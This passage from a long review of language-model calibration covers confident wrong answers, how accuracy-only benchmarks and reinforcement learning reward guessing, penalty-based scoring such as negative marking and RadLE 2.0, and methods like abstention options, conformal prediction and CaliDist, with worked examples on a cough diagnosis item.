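| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

The full method beat unadjusted confidence and sampling consistency on every model, although for Qwen3-1.7B the adjusted confidence alone had a lower ECE (0.084) than the full method. The full method used five samples and five alternatives, and for Qwen3-8B it did better than sampling consistency with 100 samples. It also improved calibration for individual claims in biographies. Without the weighting, the adjusted confidence alone had an ECE of 0.358 for Qwen3-8B, worse than with no adjustment.

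The method is much weaker when developers withhold token probabilities and the model has to write its confidence as a number. For GPT-4.1, the ECE was still fairly low at 0.161, but the AUROC was only 0.605, compared with 0.750 from simple sampling. The adjustment made the confidence figures more realistic overall, but they were of little use for finding errors.

All these tests used free-form answers. A multiple-choice question already lists the alternatives, so the same division should be easy to apply if only one option can be right. The division can't help when a model gives a wrong answer 0.97 and every alternative almost nothing, because the total it divides by is already close to 1.

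### Errors without visible doubt

Training doesn't easily solve that problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their own accuracy, defined as the probability they gave to the correct option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept some topics out of training for testing.

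Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the trained models' predictions came from an added component that used the models' internal activity, rather than being stated in words.

Yax and colleagues then examined what the predictions were following. One candidate was how concentrated the option probabilities were, which they call output consistency:

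concentration = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log of the number of options)

Concentration is based on entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty in one option. The original cough probabilities of 0.38, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.08 have a concentration of 0.09. If a model instead gave asthma 0.97 and each other option 0.01, the concentration would be 0.88, but the model's accuracy would be 0.01.

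On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It therefore predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). Models trained on arithmetic again made predictions that followed concentration when the researchers tested them on medicine and general subjects.

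A plausible reason is that a model can detect how concentrated its answers are on any question, but it can learn which concentrated answers are wrong only from feedback on similar questions. The study covers small models answering without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. Still, *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models repeated the same error across samples at least as often as smaller ones. Four standard kinds of error detection struggled to catch these errors, but adding evidence from a second model helped.

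A model can even show high certainty in a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi and colleagues selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times, once with random sampling off and five times with it on. They then added an introduction unrelated to the facts. One version was a child's request for help with a school project. The other was a badly spelled story about two students taking a test, with the message that guessing was better than leaving a blank.

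Some answers became wrong. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how much the meaning varied between samples. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. That cut-off was sometimes as low as a probability of 0.5, so an error above it did not always show high certainty. But for the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9 with the child's introduction.

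These high-probability errors recurred across introductions more often than chance would predict. For the same Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of those that occurred with at least one of the two introductions occurred with both, compared with 8% for random selections of errors. *HACK* (2025) therefore treats knowledge and certainty as separate properties of an error.

Under the definitions used here, these are better classed as confident mistakes than as false certainty, because the readings agree under the prompt that produced the error. They do show that a model's knowledge can be fragile. But if a different result under another wording were enough to prove false certainty, the label would fit almost any answer that a misleading enough prompt could change.

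### What "confident while uncertain" can mean

A model can accurately be called "confident while uncertain" when it states high confidence but another specified measurement indicates uncertainty, though the phrase shouldn't be taken to imply that the model formed a single overall judgment of its uncertainty and then reported something different. Bentegeac and colleagues describe letter probabilities as a way to gauge a model's "inner doubts", but their results show only that these probabilities help predict errors.

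Research on models' internal activity suggests that they contain several separate signals related to confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that the information behind a model's stated confidence forms while the model is answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and includes more than the token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that both the accuracy and the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-7B could be predicted from its internal activity, but that the two signals were almost unrelated, so a model can contain information about its likely errors that doesn't affect the confidence it reports.

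Kumaran found a similar separation in Gemma 4. Just after the model answered, a classifier reading its internal activity could predict whether it would later stand by the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. Some difference is inevitable, because the decision depends on the model itself while correctness depends on facts it may not have. Kumaran got a stronger result by isolating a pattern of activity linked to stated confidence but not to option probabilities. Pushing this pattern towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, so the pattern influences behaviour, at least in this one model.

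The probability a model gives an answer and its stated confidence can also diverge during a conversation. In a trivia test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the probability of an answer rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 cases, and that stated confidence fell in 51 of those 172. Other models showed different patterns, so we can't assume a fixed relationship between the two measures.

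Even when all the readings indicate that a model is uncertain, they don't show why. A probability of 0.38 for post-infectious cough could come from poor medical knowledge, a vague history or two defensible options. Written reasoning is sometimes more informative. If a model writes that the history can't distinguish asthma from a post-infectious cough and then states 95% confidence in one of them, readers can see the contradiction in the reply.

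## Do scoring and training teach models to guess?

A test that gives a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one rewards guessing, because a guess can gain a mark but can't lose one. Most popular tests for language models work this way. It is less certain that these tests taught models to guess, because developers don't normally train a model on a benchmark's score, and the evidence about training itself is mixed.

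### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner chooses t between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The table shows the expected score for a blind guess among four options, for option A on the cough item, and for an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

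| t | Penalty for an error | Blind guess (0.25) | Option A (0.38) | Near-certain answer (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | −1.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.50 | −5.20 | 0.50 |

The model should choose A when wrong answers carry no penalty, and also at t = 0.25, where it would gain 0.17 points on average. At t = 0.5 it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.24 points on average. The model's confidence in A is the same in every row, so whether answering "A" is a fault depends on the scoring.

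The last column shows how false certainty can stop a penalty from working. A model that acted on a stated confidence of 95% in A would answer even at t = 0.9, because answering would gain half a point on average if that confidence were accurate. If A is right only 38% of the time, answering would lose 5.2 points on average.

### Negative marking in human exams

Examiners call such a penalty negative marking. With four options, a penalty of one third of a point gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, since 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0. With n options, the penalty needed is 1/(n − 1). Negative marking still rewards partial knowledge, since a student who can rule out one of the four options gains 0.11 points on average by guessing among the other three.

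*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists exams that penalize wrong answers or give equivalent credit for blanks, or that once did. They include India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Their instructions state the rule, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

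Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used the Spanish residency exam, which has the one-third penalty, to test whether four open models could raise their scores by leaving questions blank. They scored each model on eight exams, for a total of 32 model-exam pairs. Under one policy, the model answered every question. Under another, it answered only when its accuracy at a similar confidence level on the other seven exams suggested that it had more than a 25% chance of being right.

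The selective policy never left a blank, so it gained nothing on any of the 32 papers. Deleting the least confident tenth of each paper's answers afterward would have lowered 28 of the 32 scores. The researchers had to estimate the chance of success from past papers because using the option probabilities in this rule would never produce a blank. The largest of four probabilities that sum to one can't be below 0.25.

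The penalty also didn't stop overconfident models from doing well. Gemma-3-27B's score on the 2023 exam would have ranked it around 1,628th in the country, with 43 of 45 specialties open to it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues conclude that the penalty is too mild to reward a model whose confidence matches its accuracy.

Steeper penalties would make abstaining worthwhile. If a wrong answer lost nine points, Gemma would score about −142 per 100 questions by answering everything, and would do much better by answering nothing. To score above zero, it would have to answer only a set of questions on which it was right more than 90% of the time.

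### Why pretraining produces errors

The case for penalties is part of a larger argument by Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, about why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They blame scoring in the title of the 2026 *Nature* version, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. Georgia Tech used the same title for its notice about the article.

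One of the paper's examples clearly shows forced commitment. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The changing answers were a sign of doubt, and the instructions allowed the model to decline.

Pretraining produces a base model by fitting its probabilities to a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if every document in the collection is accurate. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. We can use any language model to sort statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. The model will make some errors when it sorts an equal mix of valid and false statements. When it writes freely, its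 error rate is at least about twice its sorting error rate, minus some corrections that are usually small.

For multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and no way to abstain, the formula is simpler:

error rate in answering ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/number of options) × lowest achievable error rate in sorting

With four options, the multiplier is 1.5, so a sorting error of 0.1 means at least 15% wrong answers. If no model of a given type can sort better than a coin flip, the sorting error is 0.5 and any such model gets at least 75% of the questions wrong, as a blind guesser would.

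Some sorting errors are unavoidable because the facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only know the date from having read it. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

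A base model could avoid all these errors by writing "I don't know" every time, but it would then match its training text very poorly. Pretraining also pushes it towards calibration. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the match, so further training tends to correct the shortfall. When the model can't distinguish the correct birthday from several others, it therefore spreads its probability over all of them and sometimes writes a wrong one.

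This part of the argument explains wrong answers but not false certainty, because a calibrated base model's probabilities still match how often its answers are correct. In GPT-4, at least, overconfidence appeared only after post-training.

### Why accuracy scores preserve guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain, but that the usual tests discourage abstaining. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model that guesses will score higher. The paper proves that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

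They then reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. The review considers only each benchmark's main score, so it leaves out the calibration error that the organizers of *Humanity's Last Exam* also report.

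The same reasoning helps explain why models pick the least incorrect option when the correct answer has been removed, since an ordinary exam never rewards them for rejecting every option.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would explain what it could gain or lose. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper mistakenly gives the middle penalty as 2.) They want to add these instructions to the main benchmarks developers already use, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software faults. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the better-known tests continued to reward guessing.

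Stating the threshold matters because the best policy depends on it. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a cautious model will outscore a bold one only when the penalty happens to be high. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model that answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold t and abstains when it is below. Researchers can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

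### Would stated penalties work?

Current models often ignore a stated penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found this even with a penalty equivalent to a threshold of 0.99, and Kim and Jung found it with much smaller penalties. These results show that stating a penalty in the prompt isn't enough to make a model cautious. They don't refute the proposal, which aims to change what developers try to improve. Those models would have scored very low on a benchmark with stated penalties, which would have given their developers a reason to fix the problem.

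The choice of threshold is also open to dispute. The Spanish exam shows that a low threshold may never reward abstention, even in a model whose confidence is informative. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. They argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if the number is arbitrary. Testing at several thresholds, including some high ones, answers most of the objection. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a referral to a doctor, so a threshold of 0.25 would be much too low.

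A harder problem is that the scoring has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, a limitation the paper acknowledges. For the cough item, the most useful reply may be that a post-infectious cough is most likely but asthma is almost as likely. A grader would give this reply the same mark as "A" alone. The penalty can discourage forced commitment, but it doesn't reward a model for explaining its doubt when it has good reason to answer.

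OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, argues that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, though some researchers consider hallucinations inevitable. It also argues that better accuracy will not solve the problem, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has only a list of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it. The practical question is how many right answers a model has to give up to avoid a wrong one.

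### Does benchmark scoring drive training?

The link between benchmarks and training is the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best policy for getting a high score, and they say that optimizing for such tests may encourage hallucinations. They don't show that this happened to any particular model. Benchmarks could have an indirect effect if developers compare several versions of a model and release the one with the highest scores, but the paper doesn't measure this.

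Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the training makes rewarded responses more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing raises the model's expected reward for the same reason that it raises a student's expected exam score. The model would learn to guess even if nobody published benchmark scores.

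Some evidence fits this account. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* abstained less than the models they were built from, and Kalai and colleagues attribute GPT-4's loss of calibration to reinforcement learning. But both results compare models before and after a whole stage of training, so something in that stage other than the reward for guessing could have caused the change.

However, Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which training on human or AI preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results don't contradict their argument, because preference training could well correct popular myths that a model copied from its training text without stopping it from guessing when it doesn't know something, such as a person's birthday.

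The idea that preference training makes models reluctant to abstain is mostly conjecture. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer definite ones, the model would learn to sound definite even without good grounds, which could make it less likely to abstain. Góral and colleagues' comparison of base and aligned models doesn't settle the question, because preference training made one of their models more willing to object.

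According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gekhman and others found that training a model on new facts reduced hallucinations at first and increased them later. An evaluation in the middle of training could therefore give the wrong impression of how often the model will hallucinate when training ends.

A good way to test the guessing explanation would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same questions. "I don't know" would earn the same reward as a wrong answer in the first copy's training, and more than a wrong answer in the second's. If only the first copy then guessed on unfamiliar questions, the difference in reward would be the cause.

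### Rewarding abstention or honest confidence

Developers can put the penalty directly into the training reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The model then earns the most by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below t. However, it may learn to abstain on every question. At t = 0.5, a model that is right 20% of the time at the start of training would lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. It would score better by never answering, and might then never learn which questions it could get right.

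Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and subtract the squared error used in the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is p and it states a confidence of c, the reward works out as follows:

expected reward = p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. On the cough item, choosing option A with an honest confidence of 0.38 earns 0.14 on average, while claiming 0.95 earns −0.18. Choosing asthma with an honest confidence of 0.33 earns only 0.11, so the model still has a reason to choose the likelier answer.

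However, p² is never negative, so under this reward an honest answer is always worth at least as much as an abstention that earns 0. The reward discourages false certainty but gives the model no reason to abstain. The penalty for errors discourages answering below the threshold but does not depend on any confidence the model states. A developer who wants to prevent both faults would need to combine the reward and the penalty. The training scheme by Guo, Gu and colleagues partly does this by penalizing errors more heavily when they come without a warning.

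These formulas describe what a perfect learner would do, but a real model may learn something cruder. Llama 3 8B, for example, partly learned to choose "none of the above" more often, whether or not that option was correct. A model trained to abstain might rely on how concentrated its answers are, as models trained to predict their own accuracy did on unfamiliar topics. It would then decline to answer when its answers vary, but still answer when it is consistently wrong.

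### A radiology test that charges for errors

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India applied this kind of scoring to medicine in RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer given with the same confidence lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero.

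The first version of the test had 50 difficult cases and scored only accuracy. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three further runs.

In one of those cases, the patient had appendicitis. GPT-5's reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn's disease, and finally returned to one of the two forms. Datta and colleagues describe this as a reluctant wrong decision. An accuracy score can miss this wavering. The test also did not penalize wrong diagnoses, so declining to answer would not have improved GPT-5's score.

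The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on the new version, or about 4.9 out of 10 per case. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or about 3.8 per case. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, but its overall score was at least 230 points lower than theirs. Because their accuracy was similar, most of that gap must come from how they assigned confidence and when they declined to answer.

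The research team found that several models would have scored much higher by declining more often. The clearest examples were open models and models trained for medicine, which attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. These results, like MedGemma's on the Spanish exam, suggest that medical training doesn't teach a model its limits.

The scoring may still encourage some exaggeration. If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, as they are at the highest, a model that is 60% sure scores best on average by claiming the highest confidence, because it is right more often than wrong and larger stakes increase its expected gain. Below 50%, it scores best by declining. Such a rule would reward a model for distinguishing confidence above 50% from confidence below it, but not for distinguishing 60% from 95%. The squared penalty avoids this because,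 as stated confidence rises, the loss for a wrong answer grows faster than the gain for a right one.

In recent models, abstention doesn't simply improve with ability. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1 because the model refuses to answer more often. It also reports that the model was the best in RadLE 2.0 at identifying cases to pass to a radiologist. Grok 4.5, in contrast, has more knowledge than its predecessor but hallucinates more, because it is also more confident in its wrong answers.

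## Which prompts and methods reduce the two failures?

Giving a model an explicit option to decline reduces forced commitment, and adjusting or retraining its confidence reduces false certainty. The gains can be large, but models with that option also decline questions they could have answered, and more accurate confidence doesn't correct a wrong answer. Most of the tests used small or older models.

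### Giving the model a way to decline

A developer can tell a model in the instructions that it may decline to answer, or add an option such as "none of these" to the list. Eltahir and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same questions about long passages, with the same answers deleted. The table shows how often models picked an option when none was correct, and how often they declined when one was correct.

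| Model | Wrong picks, permission in instructions | Wrong picks, option on the list | Declined answerable questions, option on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |

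Across all 11 models, wrong picks averaged 57% when the instructions gave permission to decline and 38% when declining was a listed option. Listing the option helped every model, but it made little difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which already declined most of these questions. Rewording the permission changed the rate of wrong picks by less than three percentage points in a test of five of the models, which used the harder format that pools the options of several questions.

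Whether the option is worth adding depends on how often the correct answer is missing. If the answer were missing from 10 of 100 questions, adding the option would prevent about five wrong picks by Qwen3-8B, but the model would decline about 17 of the 90 answerable questions. If the answer were missing from 50 of the 100, the option would prevent about 26 wrong picks, and the model would decline about nine answerable questions. The model would have got some of the declined questions wrong anyway.

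A developer can also tell the model to abstain unless it is highly confident. Handler and colleagues did this in their safety prompt, which reduced wrong picks.

### Returning several options

A program can return every option that the model hasn't ruled out, instead of making it choose one option or none. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which options to keep, and Machcha and colleagues use it in MedAbstain, their benchmark of medical multiple-choice questions.

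The method gives each option a score of one minus its probability, so unlikely options have high scores. The developer first runs the model on calibration questions, whose answers are known, and records the score of each correct option. For a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th percentile of these scores. On a new question, the program returns every option with a score at or below the cutoff.

With an assumed cutoff of 0.70, the cough item works out as follows.

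| Option | Probability | Score | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Post-infectious cough | 0.38 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B. Asthma | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes |
| C. Postnasal drip | 0.21 | 0.79 | No |
| D. Acid reflux | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

A doctor who sees "A or B" knows that asthma is still possible, which "A" alone would not show. But the output can mislead when the model is most uncertain. If the four options each had a probability of 0.25, all the scores would be 0.75 and the program would return nothing. A developer should treat an empty result as "I don't know", not as a finding that every option is wrong.

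The method guarantees that the returned set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The model's probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, because an overconfident model gets a higher cutoff. However, the calibration questions and the new ones must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if a cutoff based on exam questions is used for hospital patients, and each new model or prompt requires a new cutoff. The 90% is also an average across questions, so coverage could be 99% on easy questions and much lower on hard ones.

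The guarantee fails when the correct answer is missing from the list, because no set of wrong options can contain it. If the answer is missing from 20% of questions, coverage can't exceed 80%, whatever the cutoff. A reader can't tell from the output that the answer is missing. For example, if we delete post-infectious cough and rescale the other probabilities, asthma has 0.53, postnasal drip 0.34 and acid reflux 0.13, and the program returns asthma and postnasal drip as usual.

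One fix is to add "none of these" to every list of options and make it the correct answer to calibration questions whose correct option is missing. The guarantee then covers those questions too, provided they are about as common in calibration as in use. The sets may become much larger, because models often give "none of these" a low probability even when it is right.

Long sets are the main drawback even without this change. On MedQA, which has five options per question, reaching a 90% target took an average of 1.9 options for GPT-4.1, 2.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 3.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1's first choice alone was right 82% of the time. A set of three or four options out of five shows that the model is unsure but does little to narrow the choice.

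Set size also depends on the scoring rule. Machcha and colleagues tried a second rule, which scores each option by adding its probability to those of all the more likely options. For the cough item, the scores would be 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1.00. On questions from AMBOSS, a private collection that tests clinical reasoning, telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its average set from 2.4 options to 5.1 under the first rule but lowered it from 5.1 to 3.1 under the second. Set size therefore doesn't reliably show whether a prompt makes a model more or less certain.

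Machcha and colleagues suggest using set size to decide when a model should abstain. A simple policy would be to answer only when the set contains one option, but they don't report how many errors this would prevent or how many correct answers it would lose.

### An abstention option against missing details

MedAbstain tests what makes models more uncertain and more willing to abstain. It contains 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, each in four versions. The first is the original question, and the second adds an abstain option at a random place in the list of answers. For the third, GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact most needed to reach the correct answer and rewrote the question without it. The fourth combines both changes.

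Machcha and colleagues tested about 20 open models and four from OpenAI. The table shows the average number of options returned per MedQA question under the first scoring rule, without written reasoning or worked examples. Abstention rates are in brackets.

| Model | Original | Option added | Detail removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 (0%) | 2.65 | 2.87 (0%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 (0%) | 3.08 | 3.72 (0%) |
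| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 (1%) | 2.71 | 3.48 (3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.32 | 2.70 (3%) | 2.74 | 3.48 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.89 | 3.43 (13%) | 3.30 | 4.42 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 (38%) | 3.73 | 4.68 (49%) |

The paper's main conclusion is that the abstention option raised uncertainty and abstention far more than removing details did. In this part of the results, the option produced larger sets than removing details did for 15 of 21 models. The exceptions include the most accurate models, such as GPT-4.1 and Phi-4.

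Part of the increase comes from the list growing from five options to six. In a run with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano's average set size rose from 5.00 options to 6.00. Its sets contained the whole list both times, so the increase doesn't show whether the model became more or less uncertain.

If we measure the share of the list that a model returns instead of the number of options, the result reverses, and removing a detail has the larger effect for 18 of the 21 models. This correction probably goes too far, because a model that returns the same two diagnoses in both versions would score 40% with five options and 33% with six, even though its uncertainty hasn't changed. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two measures. Adding an irrelevant sixth option would have been a better comparison.

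The conclusion about abstention is also partly true by design, since a model can't choose to abstain if the answer choices don't include that option. To see whether missing details affect abstention, we have to compare the two versions that include it. Removing a detail raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 38% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 13% to 21%.

When Qwen2.5-7B could abstain, its accuracy on the complete questions fell from 54% to 38%. If the answers it still gave were unchanged, then out of every 100 questions it abstained on about 16 it would have answered correctly and about 22 it would have answered wrongly. Whether that is better overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

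The OpenAI models never abstained. The basic prompt probably contributed, because it contained a statement that one option was correct, an instruction to make a "best effort" and no mention of abstaining. A scoring fault is also possible, since some of the OpenAI results are identical for complete and incomplete questions. Adding step-by-step reasoning or four worked examples to the prompt made little difference to how often models abstained, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less in thinking mode.

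Machcha and colleagues also asked people to review 50 of the questions. The reviewers judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of the 49 incomplete questions they labelled. The Qwen models being tested abstained on only five of those 38, missing 87% of the cases where abstention was appropriate. The models also abstained on two questions that a clinician could have answered. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But about 78% of abstentions made at random would be appropriate, compared with five of the models' seven (71%), so these few cases don't show that the models abstained on the right questions.

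### Why *CLEAR* found a mixed effect

In *CLEAR*, Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" as an answer option reduced wrong picks for some models and increased them for others. The choice of models can't explain most of the contrast with MedAbstain, because the two studies share about ten models. Both also use MedQA. GPT-4o, one of the shared models, behaved similarly in both studies, choosing "I don't know" less than 3% of the time in *CLEAR* and never abstaining in MedAbstain.

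MedAbstain added an option to decline where there had been none, so abstention could only rise from zero. *CLEAR* instead added "I don't know" to lists in which "None of the Above" had already replaced the correct answer. A model that switched from "None of the Above" to "I don't know" would be declining in a different way, not making fewer wrong picks.

*CLEAR* recorded which option a model chose, while MedAbstain calculated uncertainty from probabilities, so its measure could rise without any change in the model's behaviour. When GPT-4o could abstain, its average set grew from 2.54 options to 2.95, but it never abstained.

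Wording probably also matters, because choosing "None of the Above" asserts that every option is wrong, which abstaining doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38% of the complete MedQA questions, but on journal cases with no correct answer in *CLEAR*, it chose "None of the Above" less often than random guessing would. The questions and instructions also differed, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

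In *CLEAR*, adding an "I don't know" option raised four small models' wrong picks on two question sets by 10–30% when the models reasoned in text, but sharply reduced them when the models answered directly. Developers should therefore test an abstention option with the exact model and prompt they will use, and count both the wrong picks it prevents and the correct answers it loses.

### Testing whether an answer holds

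A developer can also challenge a model's answer and lower the confidence assigned to it if the model changes its answer. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) does this with one misleading prompt for each option the model rejected. Some prompts assert that another answer is right, for example by attributing it to Wikipedia, and others ask whether it could be right. A third kind inserts a misleading sentence into the question.

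The method then combines two measures:

reliability = (1 − switching) ÷ change in confidence

Switching is the share of prompts that changed the answer, weighted by the model's confidence in the new answers. The change in confidence is the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence under the misleading prompts. The program converts reliability into a number between 0 and 1, using a curve fitted on 200 questions with known answers, and multiplies the original confidence by that number.

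Suppose a model answers A on the cough item with 95% confidence. It switches to asthma with 80% confidence when a prompt suggests that diagnosis, but keeps A with 90% and 95% confidence when prompts suggest the other two. Switching is 0.80 ÷ 3 = 0.27, the change in confidence is 0.07, and reliability is 11. If the model had kept A every time, with an average confidence of 94%, reliability would be 100. The answer would therefore lose more of its confidence in the first case.

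Jawad and Caragea tested six models on seven tasks and report that average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.07. With prompts that asserted another answer, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.126 to 0.047 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.232 to 0.020 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. With the same prompts, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.016 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.125 to 0.033 on AQuA. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on CommonsenseQA from 0.70 to 0.78, so it did more than lower every confidence figure by the same amount.

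CaliDist also did better than sampling each question 15 times, but that comparison is uneven because only CaliDist had a curve fitted to known answers. Two other methods that learned from the same 200 examples came much closer to CaliDist. On a task that asks how two sentences are related, their ECEs were 0.035 and 0.033, compared with 0.028 for CaliDist, and one of them had a better Brier score than CaliDist.

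These results used token probabilities. The method hardly helped when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stated their confidence in words or numbers. With the asserting prompts, GPT-4o-mini's ECE on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.085 to 0.086, and Gemini's rose from 0.106 to 0.115.

The formula may be part of the reason. If a model switches its answer every time but always states 95% confidence, its change in confidence is zero. The program adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the model's reliability score becomes enormous and it ranks above a steady model. Models that keep repeating the same confidence figure could easily trigger this problem.

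The method requires one extra run per rejected option, or three for the cough item, plus the 200 questions with known answers. It never replaces an answer, so accuracy doesn't change. It reduces false certainty, but it reduces forced commitment only if the developer withholds answers whose adjusted confidence is too low. It also can't detect a mistake that the model repeats under every challenge.

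### Training a model to report its doubt

Guo and colleagues (not the *CLEAR* team) tested two kinds of training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. One teaches a model to state its confidence after answering, and the other to write a marker when its reasoning becomes doubtful. They used factual questions without answer options, so it isn't known whether the gains carry over to multiple choice.

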